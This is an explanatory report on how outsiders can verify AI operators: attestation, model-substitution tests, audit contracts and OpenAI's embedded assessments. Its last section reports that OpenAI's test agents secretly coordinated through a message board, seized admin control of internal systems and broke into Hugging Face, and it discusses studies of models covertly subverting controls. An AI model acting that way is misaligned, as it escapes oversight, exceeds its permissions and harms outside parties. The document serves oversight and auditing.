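Meta's system for WhatsApp uses AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Cloudflare keeps the log of approved versions, which makes it harder for Meta to change the list on its own. Meta describes the log as a simple third-party one, not built on a Merkle tree, and Trail of Bits found that it relies on one party being honest.

Meta makes its programs available to eligible researchers. It keeps its models and system prompts private, but their hashes go into the log. If a Meta employee changed a system prompt for an hour, an outsider could see that a new version had appeared, but not what instructions it contained. Meta would have to show the text to an auditor, who could then check it against the hash.

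WhatsApp users can also turn on a report that records their requests and the attestation of each machine that handled them, with Cloudflare's signature and the time. The operator cannot later withdraw this evidence. The feature is off by default, so few people are likely to have a report when a dispute begins.

Google's Private AI Compute runs models on the company's own AI chips. Google says that only attested programs can run on the trusted machines and that administrators cannot get into them. Ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the system. The review did not cover the phone apps or the part of the platform that uses AMD's technology. The consultants found that timing differences at the relay that hides users' addresses could, under certain conditions, reveal who the users were. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google considered the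 risk low because traffic from many users creates a lot of noise.

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) presents a research design from Anthropic, which describes its work as early. In this design, a small program called a loader is the only software that can decrypt the model weights or pass a customer's decrypted request to the AI chip. A separate key server releases the decryption keys only after the loader's machine has proved which software it is running. Most of the other software can then change often without affecting confidentiality.

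The company that runs the key server decides which software counts as trustworthy. If Anthropic runs it, the design protects Anthropic from its own insiders and thieves, but gives a customer little independent proof of what is running. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers, which would be more useful to an auditor.

A smaller operator could buy some of this from a cloud provider. In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of one Google Cloud service could have Intel check their attestations instead of Google. They also released open-source tools for encrypting prompts so that only an attested server can read them. The savings operator could use such a service to show its partner bank which software it runs, though both companies would have to trust Intel, rather than Google,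 to check the attestation.

### What attestation leaves to trust

All the other checks depend on the chip maker's signature. If a chip maker certified a false key, because of a dishonest employee or a government order, a computer could falsely report that it was running any software. Meta excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers from the threats it defends against. Apple's requirement for two independent vendors reduces this risk where it applies, because an attacker would need to compromise both.

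Physical access is a bigger worry when the operator is the suspect. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated some of these hardware protections. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop such attacks. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's threat model does not fully cover advanced physical attacks. Meta responded to Trail of Bits' finding by adding controls over which processors its system trusts.

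The vendors' position is reasonable if a customer fears a hacker or an administrator working remotely, but much less reassuring if the customer distrusts an operator that owns the building. An operator that extracted a chip's signing key could produce reports about software the chip had never loaded. Apple photographs server components in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks after delivery. Anthropic's design relies on its computing suppliers to protect their data centres. The savings operator would provide better evidence by renting machines from a cloud provider than by using its own, because the operator's staff could not open the rented servers.

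Attestation can also pass when the surrounding software has a fault. Trail of Bits found 28 issues in the WhatsApp system, eight of them high severity. In one, the system read a settings file after taking the measurement, so a malicious Meta employee could have used that file to load a program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. In another, the system relied on what the processor's internal software reported about its own security patches, which a compromised version could report falsely. Trail of Bits also found that the machines running the language models did not verify the attestation of their graphics chips.

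Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, which were low-severity or informational, and gave reasons for each. The results are encouraging for the finished product, but they also show that a system can have many flaws even when its attestation verifies correctly. The auditing firm expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

Even perfect attestation identifies a program without showing what it does. Developers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into the program that runs. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could insert a secret way in whenever it compiled the login program. It would also detect when it was compiling a new version of itself, and add the code for both behaviours to the new compiler. The attacker could then delete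 that code from the compiler's source, and anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong.

A partial defence is a reproducible build, in which outsiders compile the published source code and check that they get an identical program. This catches an operator that publishes one version and runs another. It catches Thompson's trick only if some of the outsiders use a compiler without the same hidden code. Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducible builds for the WhatsApp system a high-severity problem, and wrote that Meta had made progress but full reproducibility remained difficult.

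Apple publishes the finished programs, which avoids part of the problem because researchers can study what actually runs, but reading a finished program is much slower than reading source code. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) argues that attestation alone cannot rule out weaknesses or backdoors, and proposes combining published code with reviewers who are accountable for what they approve.

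An attested model can also behave badly. Its hash identifies the weights, but nobody can tell everything a model will do by inspecting its weights. If the savings operator had trained its model to favour accounts that pay the operator a commission, the model would still have a valid measurement. Approved software can also reveal private data. To get current information, WhatsApp's AI can send search queries based on the user's prompt out of the protected environment in plain text. Meta discloses this, limits the queries to five per prompt and 100 characters each, and lets users turn the feature off.

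### Comparing answers with a reference model

Most operators do not offer attestation. Many rent their model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The supplier could save money by secretly substituting a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores each weight with less precision. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how this can undermine products that depend on the API and invalidate published test results. Asking the model for its name is a poor check, because the supplier may have instructed it to give a particular name.

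A better check compares many answers from the API with answers from a copy of the model that the auditor trusts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) turned this comparison into a formal test. The auditor sends the same prompts to both systems, and the test measures whether answers from different systems differ more than answers from the same system do. One version measures the difference between two answers by counting how many characters have to change to make them match.

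*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same mathematics to AI agents by comparing which tools they choose, and its version is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the auditor gives both systems a task that they can begin in any of three ways:

| First action | Reference model | API under test | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Query a database | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
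| Send an email | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The squared distance between the two systems is the sum of the last column, 0.08. It would be zero if they behaved identically. Real samples always differ a little by chance, so the auditor needs to know how large a distance chance alone could produce. To find out, Gao and colleagues mix the two sets of answers, deal them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor can report a difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

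That risk grows with the number of tests. Twelve independent monthly tests of an honest supplier have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). An auditor should therefore repeat a failed test with new prompts before accusing the supplier.

The test in Zhu and colleagues' *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs fewer paid requests. For each prompt, according to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model. The auditor ranks them by a score based on how probable each answer is under the reference model. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any position in the ranking. If the API's answers cluster near one end over many prompts, it is running a different model. The auditor can use prompts that look like ordinary traffic, which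 makes it harder for the supplier to recognise a test and send it to the genuine model.

*KBF* (2026) tests resellers, which offer access to other companies' models, by identifying a model from the limits of its knowledge. The auditor compares the reseller's answers with those of the official API, so nobody needs a copy of the weights. Across 16 commercial services, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have made financial sense for a reseller. It raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

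Those results are good, but the trial was fairly small. If the comparisons were independent, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 16 comparisons. The evidence on missed substitutions is stronger, because a method that missed more than about 2% of them would have no more than about a 5% chance of catching 155 in a row. A reseller that knows the method might also evade it more often.

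A difference between two sets of answers does not show what caused it. The supplier may have changed the model, added a system prompt or compressed the weights, but different settings or serving software can also change the answers. The auditor should ask the supplier to explain the difference, then test the explanation.

All of these methods need a trustworthy reference. Auditors can get one for a model whose developer publishes the weights, and they can often use the official API to check a reseller. If the developer is also the only supplier, there may be nothing independent to compare with. An auditor could detect a change by comparing new answers with saved ones from last month, but would have to rely on the developer to say which version was approved.

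Statistical comparison is also weak at detecting rare substitutions. If the supplier in the example sends only 1% of requests to the other model, the differences in the table shrink from 20 percentage points to 0.2, and the squared distance falls from 0.08 to 0.000008. The auditor would need roughly 10,000 times as many answers to distinguish the substitution from chance. Zhu and colleagues count a supplier that substitutes the model for only some requests as dishonest, and note that partial substitution is considerably harder to detect.

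### Recomputing individual replies

Recomputation checks one reply at a time. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. An auditor who has the weights, the full input, the settings and the seed can run the request again and see whether the claimed model produces the same tokens.

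The two runs may not match exactly even if the supplier is honest, because different chips and software round numbers slightly differently. *DiFR* allows for this by measuring how far the reply departs from what the reference model would have produced with the same seed. It could identify a model compressed to four bits per weight from 300 tokens of output (very roughly 200 words), with an accuracy score, known as AUC, above 0.999. This means that, given one reply from the compressed model and one from the genuine model, it would rate the compressed model's reply as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time.

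Recomputation could also have exposed the missing fee instruction. Rerunning the requests from that hour with the approved prompt and the original seeds should reproduce the original replies if the assistant had received the instruction but failed to follow it. If the instruction was missing, the new replies would probably be different.

The operator must fix the seed before it produces the reply, for instance by letting the customer's app choose it. Otherwise the operator could try many seeds until a short false reply matched. The auditor also needs access to the customer's conversation and the model's weights. Companies guard their weights closely, so the recomputation might have to run on a protected computer that both sides trust.

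In principle, cryptography could remove the need to share the weights. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a reply without revealing anything else about the model. MIRI reports that producing one slows the model by several orders of magnitude. If the model ran 1,000 times slower, a two-second reply would take 33 minutes, so for now such proofs are impractical for most products.

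### How many replies to check

Recomputing every reply would double the cost of running the model, so an auditor would normally check a random sample. As with customers' receipts, the chance of finding at least one substitution is 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*, where *f* is the fraction of requests that went to a different model and *k* is the number of requests checked. With 1% of requests affected and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

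| Share of requests affected | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.13% (one hour in March) | 33% | About 2,230 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The number of random checks needed to catch a substitution depends on the share of requests affected and hardly at all on the total number of requests. At ten requests a second, the savings assistant answers about 26.8 million requests in March, and 2,230 random checks would probably be enough to catch a single hour with the wrong prompt. Catching a substitution that affects only a handful of customers would take far more checks.

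The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every substitution among the checked replies. If the test recognises only half of them, the auditor should halve *f*, and the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. A test that also wrongly flags 1% of genuine replies would produce about three false alarms in 300 checks, as many as the real substitutions the auditor could expect to find. The auditor would then need a second, more accurate test for the flagged replies.

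The sample must also be random, and the operator must not know in advance which requests the auditor will check. At ten requests a second, 300 consecutive requests would cover only 30 seconds of the month. If the operator recognises the auditor's test account, it can give that account the approved model every time, and the chance of detection may be zero however many requests the auditor sends. It is safer to choose from requests that the system has already answered, after the operator has committed to the log.

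Sampling the log can catch substituted requests only if they were logged, so the auditor should first check the log against the supplier's bill and customers' receipts.

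## Setting the terms for outside assessors

Many of the checks described so far need something only the operator can grant, such as access to the model's weights, the full log or the engineers who built the system. Operators grant such access by contract, and if the contract leaves out a system or a group of employees, the auditor can conclude less about the company.

### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the assessor

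An internal audit team consists of the operator's own employees, who check the work of other departments. A contracted auditor is an outside firm that the operator hires for a defined job. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to systems or staff that the public never sees. Details vary, but the usual arrangements are these:

| | Internal audit team | Contracted auditor | Embedded evaluator |
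|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Executives or the board's audit committee | The operator's management or board | The evaluator's employer, often subject to the operator's approval |
| Who pays | The operator, through salaries | The operator, through a fee | The operator, a charity or the evaluator's employer |
| Who can end the work | Executives or the audit committee | The operator, by cancelling or not renewing | The operator, by withdrawing access |
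| Who receives the report | Management and the board | Whoever the contract names | The operator first, then often the public in edited form |

Internal auditors can be very good at finding mistakes and dishonest insiders, because they are there all year and don't have to negotiate for each log. At the savings company, an internal auditor could have noticed months earlier that the platform engineer was able to change the prompt and hide the change.

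Internal audit teams are much less useful to an outsider who suspects management, because management employs them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that these teams have some independence from product teams, and that companies may call them "independent" for that reason, but they do not accept the teams' work on its own as credible assurance. An internal audit team is in a stronger position if only the board's audit committee can dismiss the team's head, but the board also has a reputation to protect.

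A contracted auditor has other clients, so it depends less on the operator. The contract should at least make the fee the same whatever the auditor finds. Even then, the auditor may expect to lose next year's work if its report is harsh. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A thorough audit of a leading AI company might cost $1 million, so a firm would need yearly fees above roughly $6.7 million to stay under 15%, and above $10 million to stay under 10%. A specialist firm with yearly fees of $4 million would get a quarter of its income from that one client. Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit may have to be higher for AI, because so few companies build the most advanced models.

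They also want the lead auditor to hold no shares in the company, and they want a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. So many experts have worked for AI companies or own their shares that strict rules could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

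An embedded evaluator who takes no money still depends on the operator for access. A small research group whose reputation comes from studying AI companies from the inside may worry about not being invited back. Changing who pays doesn't reduce that worry, but a contract that guarantees access for a fixed period would help.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company can give. At a low level, the auditor mostly tests a model through an API and relies on what the company says. At higher levels, the auditor sees more of the company's systems and relies less on its statements.

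| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable |
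| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective use of favourable test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
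| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything and interview all relevant staff | Most concealment; material misstatements; large undisclosed training runs, if records of computing use are adequate | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
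| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs throughout the company, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and several independently chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 |

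Only an audit at the fourth level (AAL-4) is meant to rule out serious deliberate deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues judged that level infeasible when they wrote. They described the third level (AAL-3) as very difficult at the time. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, but they say that a very sceptical party, who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat, would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high.

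They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone and that the areas sampled are typical of the rest, so a company could do everything they currently recommend and still deceive its auditor. If the savings company's management had ordered the one-hour prompt change and the deletion of its log entries, an AAL-2 auditor could easily have missed it.

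The cost figures are loose estimates, and the dates assumed that large investments would begin soon. Some of the paper's many contributors work for Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and could gain from more demand for it. That is a reason for some caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, but little reason to doubt its account of what audits would miss, since auditors have little to gain by exaggerating that.

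### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings.

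All four assessors will look mainly at alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The table draws on the assessors' own announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter, thezvi. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will open to it |
|---|---|---|
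| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would be able to tell | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that existing tests and monitors missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's actions in training and tests, and monitoring records, all for that one run |
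| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; many transcripts; documents that argue the case for a model's safety |
| Goodfire | Training runs, with the aim of finding and correcting unwanted behaviour | Model internals, which it will analyse with its own software |

Outside testers have usually had less access than this, often receiving only the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's most serious incident of the summer, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Someone who can query checkpoints and read training records has a chance of seeing such a problem as it develops.

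The scopes are narrow, however. In its first assessment, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, so finding no problems there would reveal little about OpenAI's other training runs. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have agreed in principle on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

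Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting their controls, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so in internal use, and whether their written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, named models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. An outsider would find it hard to tell which reason applied, since a damaging document about a model will often contain trade secrets too.

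Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the fullest terms. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. They can ask for more access as they go, and OpenAI will decide on each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or straight to the committee.

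Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot. OpenAI is providing computing power, devices and desks, and must approve each person Transluce sends.

Goodfire's agreement looks the least like an audit. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it closely resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is right, Goodfire has shown that it can refuse OpenAI, but an assessor should still declare a possible sale as an interest. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much reason to trust what OpenAI says about them.

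### Interviews, internal messages and publication

Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has selected, although it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore couldn't discuss a problem with Apollo in confidence, because OpenAI would hear of the approach.

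Suppose that five of an operator's 200 technical staff know that a monitoring program was off for a week. If an assessor interviews 20 people chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the five is about 41%. With 40 interviews, it rises to 68%. If management chooses the 20 and wants to keep the matter quiet, the chance may be close to zero. Random selection doesn't guarantee that the assessor will find out, since an employee who knows may say nothing, but it prevents managers with something to hide from choosing who is interviewed. An assessor can also select people likely to know, such as everyone on duty that week.

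Even useful information from an interview may not appear in Apollo's reports. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo about the missing week. Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit because an engineer may misremember and a published rumour could be unfair to OpenAI, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to contradict its documents.

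Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. Such messages often show what people believed before anyone wrote the official version. Without them, an assessor might confirm that a safety review took place but not learn that the reviewers had complained of having only an hour to do it.

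OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls the wording of its own report, though OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Both assessors can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. This improves on an earlier review, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary, but could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

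Transluce has agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters more than the redactions because outsiders know least about these systems. The Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as independent, will receive the full findings. Its members could insist on changes, but the public would have to take their word that they had acted on the findings.

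### Whether this is employee-level access

Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. That is strong evidence, since Transluce negotiated the terms and has every reason to present them favourably. METR wrote in October that outside evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts that standard with the November terms, and objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

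Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders, are also critical of the new arrangements, which they say make it easy for the company to keep things hidden. They may resent their dismissal, but they knew OpenAI's systems and had worked closely on an earlier outside investigation there. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access in the week he left. He asked colleagues why there was any negotiation, given Altman's pledge, and says nobody had a good answer. Mowshowitz adds that, whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking openly to assessors.

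OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, also presents the assessments as support for OpenAI's commitments under that autumn's White House accord.

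The reply is a fair defence of a pilot, but the pilot still doesn't match the pledge. "Employee-level access" is vague, since a large company doesn't let every employee see everything, but the assessors, unlike ordinary employees, can't message a member of staff without asking for permission. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as voluntary and useful work by credible groups, but his conclusion that they fall well short of what Altman promised seems right. He also points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which many outsiders would want checked first.

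On the AAL scale, Transluce's six-week assessment is closest to the first level, although its access to internal tests and transcripts goes beyond that level. Apollo's four-month assessment is closer to the second, but only within a limited subject. None of the assessors has the authority to examine anything they choose, as the third level requires. A favourable report from any of them is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has hidden nothing.

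The terms may improve. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and examine how test results influence decisions to release them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, offers a standard for judging any new agreement. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. It also recommends that assessments cover, at a minimum, the monitoring of internal AI agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's first phase concentrates on alignment, with some work on monitoring, and none of the four assessments is chiefly about the permissions of the company's agents.

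### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a different concern, because the two companies already do business together.

Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep assurance work strictly separate from services such as consulting. A firm paid to help clients adopt an AI company's models has a reason to avoid publishing anything that would put those clients off, even if the AI company never asks for a favourable report. Its staff may also have to assess models that their own colleagues have recommended.

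The usual limit on income from one client would not catch this. Accenture is so large that Anthropic could hardly provide 10% of its fees, but the partner who leads the work might depend on Anthropic for most of a year's results. A customer or regulator should therefore ask:

- how much Accenture earns from work that involves Anthropic's products, as well as from Anthropic itself
- whether anyone who sells or manages that work can influence the assessors' pay, promotion or findings
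- whether the assessors have previously installed or recommended the models they are examining
- whether Accenture could publish a critical report without Anthropic's consent.

Good answers would make the arrangement more credible, and a large firm has advantages over a small non-profit, such as staff who can work for years on one client and lawyers who can resist pressure. But publishing the business ties does not remove them. Anthropic would be more likely to persuade people who already distrust it if a second assessor with no such ties checked a sample of the same evidence. The questions about interviewees, internal messages and redaction apply here as they do at OpenAI, because even an assessor with no financial interest would miss whatever the contract barred it from seeing.

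### Protecting the operator from its assessors

An outside assessor with access to unreleased models is another insider, so an operator has good reason to be careful. Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies feared evaluators might take secrets to rivals. If the same few specialists work for several AI companies, one of them could also reveal a secret without stealing anything, by asking an unusually well-informed question. Privacy law may also restrict who can see training data, and export controls may bar some foreign nationals from certain technical information.

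When METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring, each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building. They still saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. The review found real flaws, which suggests that an assessment can be useful even under tight physical security.

Companies negotiating a merger face a similar problem, because each needs to see a competitor's secrets before deciding whether to go ahead. They often use a "clean team", whose members can read the confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would give them an unfair advantage. An AI company could do the same by letting two assessors read the most sensitive code and report their conclusions to the rest of the team. It could also divide the work so that no assessor sees every part of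 a system.

The operator can further limit the damage by treating assessors like anyone else in its inventory of administrator power. Most assessors need to read settings and logs but not to change, deploy or delete anything. If a test involves changing a model, they can work on a copy. The savings company could give its assessor a read-only account, record each use of it and close it when the work ends.

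These precautions can also weaken the assessment. An operator that supplies the laptop may be able to see every search and test question. It could then prepare explanations in advance or train the model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that protect the operator's secrets but stop the operator from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system with the non-profit OpenMined, using protected graphics chips, though only on small models not in live use.

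Where that is impractical, the operator can promise not to keep test questions or train on them. The assessor can check the promise by hiding unusual strings of text in the questions and looking for them in later models. The device's activity log could go to a third party, who would open it only if someone had credible grounds to suspect a leak.

Vetting needs limits as well. OpenAI can screen Transluce's people for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable grounds. But an operator could use the same power to keep out a critic who is likely to find faults in the system. A contract can require written reasons for each rejection within a week, let the assessor appeal to someone outside the operator's management, and allow the final report to state how many people the operator rejected.

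### A checklist for the contract

An outsider cannot judge an assessment without knowing the terms under which it was done. Transluce plans to publish the conditions it works under, following AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that also requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

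An assessor can use the checklist below before signing, and a reader of the report can use it afterwards. If a term is missing, the work can still be useful, but the assessor should omit the conclusion listed beside that term from the report.

| Contract term | Conclusion the assessor cannot draw without it |
|---|---|
| The assessor may follow evidence into systems outside the original scope | That a problem in one system is absent from the others |
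| The assessor can verify that the version under test is the one in use | That the results apply to what customers or staff are using |
| Access includes checkpoints and versions without safety filters | How the model would behave if the filters failed, or when a fault first appeared |
| The assessor chooses which log entries and documents to examine | That the sample is typical of the rest |
| Suppliers send bills and records of computing use directly to the assessor | That the operator has no undisclosed models or training runs |
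| The assessor chooses whom to interview and can speak to them without managers knowing | That staff have no serious concerns |
| The assessor can search internal messages on agreed subjects | That people made decisions in the way the official documents describe |
| The operator cannot watch the tests, keep the questions or train on them | That a good result reflects the model's ordinary behaviour |
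| The operator preserves all relevant records from the day of signing | That a missing record never existed |
| The fee does not depend on the findings, and the report discloses all business between the two sides | That the assessor had no financial reason to be lenient |
| The operator can reject or remove an assessor only for listed reasons, with a right of appeal | That the team was free to include the operator's critics |
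| The assessor may publish its conclusions and list every refusal and redaction | That the public report includes the most serious findings |
| A board committee or regulator receives the full report directly from the assessor | That anyone with power over management knows what the assessor found |
| The operator reports major changes, and the findings expire on a set date | That the findings still hold |
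| The assessor can return to test repairs | That the operator has fixed the problems |

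## Reconstructing an incident from the operator's records

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of copies as agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them began communicating through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of those helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face's announcement the next day and accepted responsibility on 21 July.

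Most of the evidence was on OpenAI's computers. The company invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine part of it. This was separate from the two organisations' review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer. They write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They published on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own technical report.

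### Seven questions and what they left out

On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did different copies of the models collaborate, and how?
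7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It was a fair question, even though a flawed test reflects less badly on a company than a flawed model. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

The agreement did not allow the researchers to examine anything else, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. This left out the message boards that agents had been using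 since May and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own network, which continued until 19 July.

The exclusions matter because OpenAI missed several warning signs, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

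OpenAI also says that the message board's existence was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Both statements could be true if the staff on call never passed on what they had found. An investigator could check this by interviewing the staff and reading their messages from that week, but the seven questions were only about the agents' conduct.

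### Six days on OpenAI's premises

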